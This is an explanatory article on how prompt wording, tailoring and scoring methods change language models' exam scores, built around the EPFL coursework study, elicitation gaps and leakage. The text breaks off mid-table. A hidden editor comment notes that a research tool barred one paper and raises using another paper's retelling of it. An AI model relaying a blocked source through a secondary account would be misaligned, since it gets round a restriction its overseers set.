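# How Prompt Wording and Tailoring Change AI Scores on Academic Tests

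## What a prompt contributes to a test score

Researchers, developers and universities test large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, on academic questions ranging from school arithmetic to doctoral-level science. They report the share that a model answers correctly. That share depends on the model, the questions and the prompt, which is everything the model receives besides its training: the instructions, the question, any worked examples, any role or course material, and the required form of the answer. Two evaluators who give the same model the same exam can therefore publish different scores if their prompts differ.

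### One exam question under three prompts

In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. One multiple-choice question reads, "In which of the following cases does JOS acquire the big kernel lock?" JOS is a small operating system written for teaching, and the lock stops two processors from running its core at once. The options are an interruption while a processor runs a user's program, an interruption while it runs the core, the switch from the core back to a user's program, and the start-up of an additional processor.

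An evaluator can pose this question with three different prompts while keeping the question, options and answer key the same. The first prompt only tells the model to output all the correct choices. The second changes a few words of that instruction so that the model has to write out its reasoning step by step before it names the choices. The third puts a line such as "You are an expert in operating systems" before the question, along with a similar problem from the same course and its solution. Unlike the second prompt, which adds only a request for working, the third adds information by naming the subject and giving the model a pattern to copy.

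*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the instruction or question the directive. A prompt may also include examples, a required output format, style instructions, a role, and additional information such as course notes. Some of this can go into a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. For a test of several hundred questions, the evaluator writes what Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?* (2024), call an instruction template, a text with a gap where a program inserts each question in turn. They found that well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM came with a single template per task. A generic prompt, or unadapted prompt, is one that an evaluator uses unchanged for every question in a test.

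A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt has a few. The examples can come from a person or a program. Borges and colleagues found one similar problem for each question by having software turn every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the solved question whose numbers were closest. Examples that show the reasoning take more work to make. For these, GPT-4 drafted solutions to questions from each course, and subject experts chose the best and corrected it where necessary.

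A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 as a few-shot method, with examples that showed the intermediate steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the drawback that somebody had to write a new prompt for each new kind of problem, so the technique was already a form of tailoring. Kojima and colleagues then developed a generic zero-shot version, which replaces the examples with a request to think step by step.

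The answer format specifies what the model should produce and helps a marking program find the answer. Long chains of thought discuss wrong options as well as right ones, so Borges and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read each response and extract the chosen letters. A model can lose a mark at this stage even if its response contains the right answer.

Assigning the model a role is the most popular prompting technique. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that programmers had written into software, found that role assignment made up over 45% of the techniques it counted, despite reports that roles do little in more recent models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends a role, but for its effect on the model's behaviour and tone rather than on exam marks. In academic tests, a role such as "You are an expert in operating systems" also discloses the course topic, which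 Borges and colleagues describe as an extra hint. If such a line raises a score, the persona may have contributed nothing.

Much of the research on chain of thought used models that answered immediately unless a prompt told them to reason first. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write out reasoning without being asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes GPT-5.5 as producing internal reasoning before it responds. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which uses the earlier o3 and o4-mini as examples, says that "think step by step" is unnecessary for such models and can sometimes hinder them. It also recommends trying a prompt without examples first. For these models, the first two versions of the JOS question are nearly the same prompt.

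Prompt wording still has some influence on reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models vary how much they reason from request to request. At the default "effort" setting they almost always reason before they answer, at low effort they skip it for simple tasks, and a sentence in the prompt can make them reason more or less. An evaluator who adds "Answer directly" to keep the replies short may also suppress some of the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

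### Five degrees of tailoring

A tailored prompt is one changed to suit a test, a course or a single question. These levels of tailoring differ mainly in how much the evaluator has to know.

| Degree | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses one generic prompt throughout | The type of question: one right choice, several, or a free answer |
| To the test | Writes or selects one prompt for this test | Its level, instructions and marking rules, and perhaps some practice questions |
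| To the course | Adds the course name, notes, conventions or solved problems | Which course each question belongs to, and that course's material |
| To the question | Gives each question its own examples or hints | The content of the question, plus a bank of solved problems or enough of the subject to write a hint |
| Interactive help | Reads the model's answers and replies to them | Enough to tell a good answer from a bad one |

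A prompt tailored to a test is written with that particular test in mind, but it is easy to confuse with a generic prompt because both stay the same from question to question. For example, some EPFL courses deduct more for a wrong choice than for a blank, and a prompt that mentions this penalty gives the model a reason to leave doubtful questions unanswered. Borges and colleagues used one marking scheme for all courses, with zero points for a wrong answer, so their prompts did not need to mention a penalty.

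Tailoring a prompt to a question can mean retrieving the most similar solved problem or writing a hint. A program can do the retrieval with a bank of solutions and no understanding of the question. A person who writes a hint has to understand the question and may well know the answer, so the hint risks leakage, which means giving away part of what the test is supposed to measure. For example, naming the theorem that solves a problem is unfair if choosing the theorem was the hard part. Telling a model that a question can have several correct choices is fair, since exam papers tell students the same.

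When a person helps a model interactively, the score reflects the work of both. Borges and colleagues did not test this. Some of their prompts gave the model its own answer and asked it to look for errors, but the wording was fixed and no person had read the answer. They acknowledge that a student working on a single question could spend more time and guide the model interactively, and that their figures may therefore understate what students can achieve. This argument applies to generic prompts more widely.

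### Four ways to sum up several prompts

An evaluator who tries more than one prompt has more than one score to report. For example, they might ask five questions with each of three prompts, marking a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
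| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| At least one prompt correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The mean over prompts is 53.3%, or eight correct answers out of fifteen. This is the average score to expect for a user who words the request however comes to mind, without knowing which wording works best. Mizrahi and colleagues want model developers to report this mean as standard practice, because one unusually good or bad template has little effect on it.

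Prompts B and C tie for the best single-prompt score, at 60%. This score is the relevant one for a company that builds a product around one fixed template and is able to search for a good one. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen template on questions that weren't used to choose it, since the winner of any such comparison wins partly by luck.

The majority vote, which takes the answer most prompts agree on, scores 40% here. Borges and colleagues use it to represent a student who knows nothing about the subject, asks in several ways and trusts the most common answer. On questions 3, 4 and 5, only one prompt was right, and the 40% assumes that the other two gave the same wrong answer each time. If their answers differed, there would be a three-way tie, and choosing at random would raise the expected score to 60%. Voting can score below the average prompt because it gains marks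 where most prompts are right, as on question 2, but loses them where only one is.

No two free-text answers are identical, so Borges and colleagues graded all eight answers to each question and took the most frequent grade. A student cannot do that before handing in the work, so for these questions the majority figure describes the typical quality of an answer and is hard to read as a strategy anyone could follow.

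The per-question maximum counts a question as solved if at least one prompt solved it, which gives a score of 100%. Borges and colleagues relate this measure to a student who could not produce the answer but can recognise it among several candidates. It is the highest score the three prompts could reach if the best answer to each question were always selected, and no single prompt comes near it.

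Both papers use the term "maximum performance" but define it differently. Mizrahi and colleagues average each prompt's score over the questions and then take the highest average (60% in the example). Borges and colleagues take the best prompt's score on each question and then average those scores (100%). The second figure can never be lower than the first, and it can be much higher. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best prompt's score by one minus its lead over the mean. In the example, this is 0.60 × (1 − 0.067), or 0.56. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports the maximum as Mizrahi and colleagues define it, along with the average and a combined score.

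### Scores that move, scores that are too low, and chance

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score or answers change when the prompt changes but the questions stay the same. In the example, the scores range from 40% to 60%. B and C have the same score, but their answers differ on four out of five questions, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's success rate on individual questions without significantly changing its score on the whole test. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave 198 doctoral-level science questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that did not reason before answering, and ran each prompt 100 times per question. They found no significant overall difference between a prompt that began "Please answer the following question" and one that began "I order you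 to answer the following question". But the success rates differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme cases out of 198, but with 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

An elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score the same model would reach with more skilled work to draw out its best performance. Suppose a fourth prompt, D, includes the course notes and gets four of the five questions right. Then even the scores from B and C were 20 points below what the model could reach, and nothing in the table would have shown it. A gap can also exist without any sensitivity, since A, B and C could have produced identical answers and still scored lower than D.

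*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, traces the diagnosis to Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, three organisations that evaluate advanced models. It argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. An elicitation gap can therefore be measured only against a stated amount of effort.

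Answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Meincke and colleagues set it to zero, the least random value, and still got inconsistent answers. With their standard prompt, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs was 17.7 percentage points lower than the share it answered correctly in at least 51. They match the 100-run standard to uses where no error is tolerable, a 90-run standard to uses where a human rate of error is acceptable, and the 51-run standard to cases where a user asks repeatedly and takes the majority answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarises repeated runs by their average, by a high percentile (which it calls "aptitude"), and by the gap between high and low percentiles (which it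 calls "unreliability").

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this run-to-run variation prediction noise, and separates it from data noise, which arises because any test contains only a sample of the questions it might have contained. *Brittlebench* (2026) brings in the prompt as well. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, P the prompt and R the run, the total variance of Y splits into three parts:

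$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E[Y \mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(E[Y \mid D,P])\big] + E_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]$$

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, the second is prompt sensitivity, and the third is run-to-run variation. In the five-question example, differences between questions account for 0.071 of the 0.249 total, or 29%. The other 71% combines prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation, which can't be separated because each prompt ran only once per question. For the same reason, *Brittlebench* treats its reported prompt component as an upper bound.

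*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as variants of one measurement only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. The "Please" and "I order" prompts meet this rule. The three versions of the JOS question do not, because one adds reasoning and another adds content, so a difference between their scores reflects the added help as well as the wording. The same paper notes that averaging over more questions, wordings and runs reduces the random part of the error, but that any single design still carries the effects of choices such as the model, temperature and scoring method. Averaging does not remove an elicitation gap either, since more runs of prompt A would measure its score more precisely but would not bring it closer to D's.

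## Why one generic prompt may understate what a model can do

If a model scores 60% on an exam under one generic prompt, it can evidently score about 60%, and with a better prompt it might do better. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reason this way about tests for dangerous abilities. They call the results a lower bound on the risk, meaning a figure that the true value may exceed, because evaluators cannot always draw out everything a model can do. For exams, the argument runs as follows:

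1. A capability is what a model can do under some suitable conditions. It need not appear under all of them.
2. A success under fair conditions shows that the model has the capability.
3. A failure under one prompt shows only that the model failed with that prompt.
4. A score from one generic prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

The argument that one generic prompt may understate a model's ability is strongest for new, free-response questions. It is weaker when the model can guess the answer or has seen the question before, and it always depends on which prompts count as fair.

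### Capability under suitable conditions

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt this distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a task's standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the subject because they panic.

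The phrase "ideal conditions" is vague. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make it much more specific by treating the prompt as one of a test's background conditions. They compare it to the lighting in a room where a man inspects vases to tell Ming pieces from forgeries. He may fail in poor light, but he still has the skill. Likewise, a model with the same capabilities can fail a question under one template and pass it under another.

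On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably correct across questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. As shorthand, they say the model succeeds when it "tries", without claiming that models have intentions.

The clause about trying excludes correct answers that a model reaches without attempting the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. They propose a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator only rewords the question, such as by asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model in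 their example fails the first condition because it would answer 57 for any pair of numbers.

An evaluator who follows this account runs the questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs. They also distinguish two ways a prompt can raise a score. Worked examples help a model attempt the intended task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

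*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition, but some researchers use the word much more generously. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measures capability as the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent attempts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, that chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that gets a question right one time in twenty has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. This figure is useful when a program can check every attempt and keep the correct one. An exam candidate submits one answer without being told which draft was right, so the reliability condition fits exams better. The generous definition also fails on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

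### What a success shows

A single correct answer is weak evidence of what a model can do, because it could be luck. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. UNIFORM could produce perfect exam answers, but nobody would conclude that it can do physics. Evaluators therefore ask many questions, since a high score across all of them is unlikely to be luck.

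Even reliable success on a test can mislead us about what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin recount a 2019 study in which McCoy and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, could explain most of its success. When the researchers wrote examples in which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. More questions of the original kind would not have exposed the problem, because the rules worked on those too.

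Even with a fair prompt, success therefore shows capability only if the questions are ones that a shortcut would get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* argues that neither passing nor failing one test proves whether a model has a capacity.

### What a failure shows

A test can require skills other than the one it is meant to measure, and developmental psychologists call these requirements task demands. A young child may fail a reasoning task because the question is confusing or because there is too much to remember at once. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the sum into a story about shopping adds a reading task without changing the arithmetic.

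Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). None had received the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For each of four abilities, they compared a method with high demands and a method with lower ones:

| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing number patterns | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to given answers |
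| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right answer and the intuitive one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | A prompt asks which word comes next | Researchers read off the probability of the word |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | A prompt asks which of two sentences is better | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

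In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

The methods with lower demands generally gave better results, and their advantage tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for every ability except resisting the intuitive answer, though in the Pythia family of models the advantage hardly changed with size in three of the four tests. Hu and Frank also tested two of the abilities in a 7-billion-parameter model at different points in its training, and the model showed both earlier when tested with the lower-demand methods. They tried only one wording of each prompt that asked for a judgement about language.

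These were untuned models from 2023 and early 2024. The systems of 2026 follow instructions far better, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to how they would perform. The reason to expect unequal effects still applies, though. If weaker models lose more marks because of a prompt's demands, a generic prompt can exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one as well as lower both scores.

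A test can also understate a model's ability by limiting how much the model can reason. Millière and Rathkopf cite work from 2025 in which allowing a model to reason more raised its scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. They conclude that when a model fails with little reasoning allowed, this is not reliable evidence that it lacks the competence. A model may also underperform for reasons that rewording the prompt can't fix.

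It can be hard to tell whether a requirement is part of an ability or incidental to it. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in performance as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly without a program to help them. Millière and Rathkopf agree with this reply, pointing out that people also have to keep count but can look back at the shuffled alphabet while counting.

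The same argument applies to comparisons with students. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the conditions for people and algorithms as closely as possible, including the test items, and warns that a mismatch can make an algorithm look better or worse than it is. Students sitting an exam have usually attended the lectures and learned the course's notation, and many have practised on past papers. A model given only the question and a generic prompt has had no such preparation for the course, although its training may have covered the subject extensively. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which researchers attribute human mistakes to lapses in performance but treat a model's mistakes as a lack of competence.

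If evaluators could blame every failure on the prompt, though, no test could show that a model lacked an ability. Repeating the test helps only partly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that a model that fails a task in all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the conditions of those attempts. If the prompt left out a convention that the marking scheme relied on, that omission might have caused all 128 failures, and more attempts with the same prompt would not show whether the model had the ability.

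Failure under several substantively different prompts is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure under one. Harding and Sharadin's procedure lets evaluators reach that verdict if the model succeeds under none of the conditions they try. But they can't try every possible condition, so the verdict is always provisional. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. A middling score under one generic prompt can support a claim that a capability is partly present, but a low score is weak evidence that it is absent.

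### Where the lower bound holds

Let *s(p)* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly under prompt *p*, averaged over many runs, and let *F* be the set of fair prompts. If the generic prompt *g* is in that set, then

$$s(g) \le \max_{p \in F} s(p)$$

This is true by definition, because the maximum of a set is at least as large as every member. But an evaluator only has an estimate of *s(g)* from a limited number of runs, and that estimate can be too high by luck. The right-hand side is a score on these particular questions, and it may not match what the model knows or how it would do on other questions. If *F* includes a prompt that contains the answer key, the right-hand side is 100% for any model that can copy, which makes the bound useless.

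Guessing can raise a model's score above what it knows. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It will score about 40% + 60%/4, or 55%. That may well be a lower bound on its score with a better prompt, but it overstates the model's knowledge by 15 points. An evaluator can subtract the expected gain from guessing, but the usual correction assumes blind guessing. A model that can rule out two options will gain more. *ThermoQA* (2026), a test of engineering thermodynamics, avoids the problem by asking for numerical answers without listing options.

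Memorised questions cause a bigger error. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset used to test causal reasoning. A score of 90% on memorised questions fairly predicts how the model will do on those questions again, but sets no lower bound on its score on new ones. A more tailored prompt can't fix this, and one that names the exam and its year might make it easier for the model to reproduce a published answer. The best remedy is to use new questions. Rewording old ones is less certain to work because, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, it is unclear how much rewording would rule out memorisation.

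Another objection is that the best prompt is irrelevant to most users. Liang and colleagues, who built the HELM benchmark in 2022, used the same prompts for every model and regarded prompting as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is a separate question from what a user can do with it. They would give each model the prompt that suits it best, because the same wording can hold back one model more than another.

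Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different questions. An instructor who wants to know what students will get from a chatbot today should use the prompts students would write. For that purpose, a generic-prompt score is an estimate that could be too high or too low, rather than a lower bound, because an evaluator's tidy template may work better than a student's hurried request.

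### Fair help and leakage in a thermodynamics problem

The remaining objection is that a gain from tailoring may come from leakage. Consider an exam question about one mole of an ideal gas at 300 K:

- (a) The gas expands reversibly, at constant temperature, to twice its volume. Find the work *w*.
- (b) The same gas is instead in an insulated container and rushes into an empty chamber until it fills twice its original volume. Find the change in its entropy.

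The answer key gives −1.73 kJ for (a) and +5.76 J/K for (b). In part (b), a student who divides the heat by the temperature gets zero, because no heat enters the container. That formula is valid only for a reversible process, and this expansion is not reversible. The entropy change depends only on the initial and final states, so the student can calculate it for a reversible expansion between the same two states. This gives *R* ln 2, or 5.76 J/K, where *R* is the gas constant.

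**Stating the sign convention is fair.** Some courses count work done on the gas as positive, and others count work done by the gas as positive. A model that uses a different convention from the course's will answer +1.73 kJ in part (a) and lose the mark, although its physics is correct. Students know which convention their course uses, so a prompt that states it gives the model the same information. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a set of undergraduate thermodynamics questions, specifies units and sign conventions in the questions to avoid ambiguity. But *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025) lists inconsistent signs among the mistakes that experts found in models' solutions, including heat that flowed in the wrong direction. A model that makes such a mistake after being given the convention should lose the mark.

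**Giving the model a formula sheet is fair if students get the same sheet.** The prompt must include the whole sheet, because part of the task is choosing the right formula. An evaluator who pastes in only the formula a question needs has made that choice for the model. In a closed-book exam that tests whether students remember the formulas, even the full sheet would give the model answers it is being tested on.

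**Naming the method is usually leakage.** If the prompt for part (b) says to replace the sudden expansion with a reversible one at constant temperature, it removes the trap and leaves little beyond substitution and arithmetic. It isn't leakage if the exam paper gives students the same instruction, because the question then tests whether they can carry out the method. In that case, leaving the instruction out of the model's prompt would be unfair.

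**Giving the first step changes what the score measures.** If the prompt supplies *R* ln 2, a correct answer to (b) shows only that the model can use a logarithm. Reporting that score as the exam result would be misleading, but it can still be informative if the evaluator labels it properly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, scores each step of a task with no help, with the correct earlier steps, and with false ones. If a model fails (b) unaided but succeeds when given the first step, the evaluator learns where it went wrong.

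These verdicts depend on what students receive and on what the test claims to measure. Giving the model the same help as students can still leave the test a poor measure of the intended skill. Suppose students had a handout with a full solution to a nearly identical problem. Giving the model that handout would make the comparison fair, but neither the model's score nor the students' would show much about the ability to choose a method unaided.

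Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test can check for leakage. The evaluator keeps the help as it is and changes the question so that the ability under test should lead to a different answer. For part (b), the changed question could have the insulated gas push a piston slowly and reversibly until its volume has doubled. The gas now cools as it expands, and its entropy does not change, so the correct answer is zero. A model that chooses its own method can get this right, but one that relies on the hint about constant temperature will answer 5.76 J/K again. If, with the hint, the model gets the original question right and the changed question wrong, the choice of method probably came from the prompt.

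Fair help, such as the sign convention and the full formula sheet, is as useful for the slow expansion as for the sudden one, and it doesn't point to a particular answer. But an unfair hint can also pass this check, which detects hints that fit only one question. A prompt that explains in general terms how to find the entropy change of any irreversible process would be correct for both questions, and it would teach the model exactly what part (b) tests. To judge whether general instruction is fair, the evaluator has to compare it with what the students had during the exam.

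<!-- For the editor: this section leaves out Lampinen's nested-grammar reanalysis. The research tool barred that paper, and the researcher left the use of Millière and Rathkopf's retelling to your decision, which the brief does not record. -->

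## Fifty university courses answered under eight prompts

The JOS question comes from the largest test of this kind on real coursework. Borges and colleagues asked two models 5,579 EPFL questions, using eight prompts for each. GPT-4 scored 55.9% when given only the question and 65.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A majority vote over all eight prompts scored 65.8%, and taking the best of the eight answers to each question gave 85.1%.

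The study offers some evidence on tailoring because several of its prompts named the course or added examples from it. On multiple-choice questions, asking for reasoning helped a lot, while naming the course helped very little. The team didn't test any prompts written specifically for one course.

The team used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as they stood in late 2023, so the scores don't indicate how well 2026 models would do on the same coursework.

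### The question bank

EPFL teaching staff supplied exams, assignments and exercises from previous years. The team kept 3,460 multiple-choice questions (62% of the total) and 2,119 open-answer questions. They come from bachelor's, master's and online courses in science and engineering, and about 30% are in French.

Borges and colleagues removed about 57% of the collected material: duplicates, questions without a solution, and questions that needed a diagram or graph. The results therefore describe only the text-only part of these courses, and the researchers think the models would have scored lower if the questions with figures had been included.

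Each model answered each question once per prompt, at a temperature of 0.8, so a difference between two prompts on a single question may be due to chance. Chance affects averages over thousands of questions much less. After people had judged the fluency of the answers, the team also switched on settings that discourage a model from repeating itself. These settings may suit an essay better than a derivation, which has to repeat the same symbols.

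### The eight prompts

All eight strategies came from published research, and the team adapted each one to three question types: multiple choice with one correct answer, multiple choice with several correct answers, and open answer.

| Strategy | What the model receives or does | Course information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The question and a line on how to answer it | None |
| One-shot | The same, preceded by the most similar question and its answer | A similar question |
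| Expert | Answers in the role of three named experts, followed by a vote | Course name, used to choose the experts |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | A request to reason step by step and then answer | Course name |
| Four-shot chain of thought | The same request, preceded by four worked examples | Course name and examples from the same subject |
| Tree of thought | An instruction to imagine three experts who reason, criticise each other and agree | Course name |
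| Self-reflect | The model's own chain-of-thought answer, with a request to check and revise it | Course name, carried over from the earlier prompt |
| Metacognitive | Instructions to clarify the question, propose an answer, criticise it and confirm it | None |

Expert prompting takes two steps. First, the model receives the line "You are an expert in [course name]" and names the three people most capable of solving the question. It then answers the question three times, once in the role of each person, and the majority answer becomes the final answer. Because these roles replace the course expert role in the second step, the course name seems to affect the answers only through the choice of people.

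A program retrieved the one-shot example. The four-shot examples came from the same group of courses and the same question type, and the subject experts' work on them was the only tailoring done by hand. Nobody wrote instructions for a particular course or question, and the prompts contained no lecture notes, notation or marking rules.

### Reasoning helped more than the course name

The paper's appendix gives a score for each strategy, with 95% margins of error between 1.3 and 1.7 points.

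| Strategy | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, open answer | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | GPT-3.5, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.1% | 62.8% | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| One-shot | 58.7% | 62.9% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Expert | 52.2% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 63.2% | 66.4% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| Four-shot chain of thought | 64.8% | 64.3% | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Tree of thought | 62.1% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 48.4% |
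| Self-reflect | 62.5% | 69.1% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Metacognitive | 63.8% | 65.9% | 49.8% | 53.9% |

Weighting these figures by the number of questions gives GPT-4 an average of 54.9% for zero-shot and 64.4% for zero-shot chain of thought. Both are slightly below the paper's headline averages, but the gap between the two prompts is about the same.

It would be easy to credit that whole gap to reasoning. But the chain-of-thought prompt also names the course and the zero-shot prompt does not, so the two differ in more than one way. Two of the other strategies help to separate the effects. These are GPT-4's multiple-choice scores:

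| | Prompt without the course name | Prompt with the course name |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 50.1% (zero-shot) | 52.2% (expert) |
| Reasons first | 63.8% (metacognitive) | 63.2% (zero-shot chain of thought) |

Reasoning adds 11 to 14 points here. Naming the course adds about two points when the model answers directly and none when it reasons first. The comparison is rough, because expert prompting also adds personas and a vote, and the metacognitive prompt has a more elaborate procedure than the chain-of-thought one. Still, the metacognitive prompt scored about as well without the course name, which would be hard to explain if the name mattered much.

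One likely reason is that a question usually makes its subject clear. A question about JOS and the big kernel lock, for example, is recognizably about operating systems. Telling the model that it is an expert in operating systems does not supply the fact it needs, which is when JOS acquires the lock. The lecture notes might contain that fact, but no prompt included them.

The hand-corrected examples also made little difference. Four-shot chain of thought scored 1.6 points higher than zero-shot chain of thought on multiple choice and 2.1 points lower on open answers. The examples were the closest the study came to giving the model course material that a person had prepared, and the result is weak evidence for tailoring.

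The retrieved example in the one-shot prompt did better. It raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score by 8.6 points, although it left the open-answer score unchanged. The appendix also lists scores by course, and weighting those by the number of questions shows that the example worked very differently in online and campus courses:

| GPT-4, multiple choice | Zero-shot | One-shot | Zero-shot chain of thought |
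|---|---|---|---|
| 16 campus courses (1,772 questions) | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| 19 online courses (1,688 questions) | 52% | 62% | 59% |

The retrieved example beat the request for reasoning in 12 of the 19 online courses and in none of the 16 campus courses. Online quizzes may contain several near-identical versions of a question, so the example could reveal much of the answer even though the team had removed exact duplicates. Or online quizzes may test recall more, where a related fact is more useful than a chain of reasoning. Checking how closely the retrieved questions matched the test questions would help decide between these explanations. Without that check, some of the 8.6 points may be due to leakage.

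The eight strategies' scores are much closer together on open answers. The zero-shot prompt for these questions is "Solve the following question:", which leaves the model free to show its working, so asking for reasoning helps less. Expert prompting, which names the course, beats zero-shot by 4.8 points. The course name may not explain that gain, because tree of thought also names the course and gained only about one point. The marks for open answers also have problems.

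GPT-3.5 gained little from any of the prompting strategies. Zero-shot chain of thought raised its multiple-choice score by 1.4 points, compared with 13.1 for GPT-4, and tree of thought lowered GPT-3.5's score by 4.3. Since two models from the same period differed this much, there is little reason to expect the strategies to rank the same way on models released years later.

The team also ran a smaller experiment that changed only the language of the instructions. With the metacognitive prompt, GPT-4 scored 65.4% on English multiple-choice questions when the instructions were in English and 61.7% when they were in French. On French questions, it scored 51.9% with English instructions and 53.1% with French ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Translating the instructions for the English questions changed the score more than expert prompting did.

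### GPT-4 as examiner

The models produced 33,904 open answers. Human graders took about five minutes per answer, so grading them all by hand would have taken roughly 2,800 hours. The team had GPT-4 grade them instead. For each answer, GPT-4 received the question and the official solution, and chose one of four grades, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0.

To check these grades, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses marked 3,732 of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Borges and colleagues found that the average grade GPT-4 gave was only about 2.75 points higher than the human average. But within individual courses, the two averages typically differed by 8.5 points, and by as much as 26. In Software Engineering, human graders gave GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers 62.2%, while GPT-4 gave them 85.9%. On individual answers, GPT-4 and the human graders chose the same grade less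 than half the time.

For a comparison of prompts, the average leniency matters less than whether the grader is equally lenient to every prompt, and it was not. The human graders marked answers from two of the strategies. These are the average marks for the answers that GPT-4 wrote:

| Strategy | Human graders | GPT-4 as grader |
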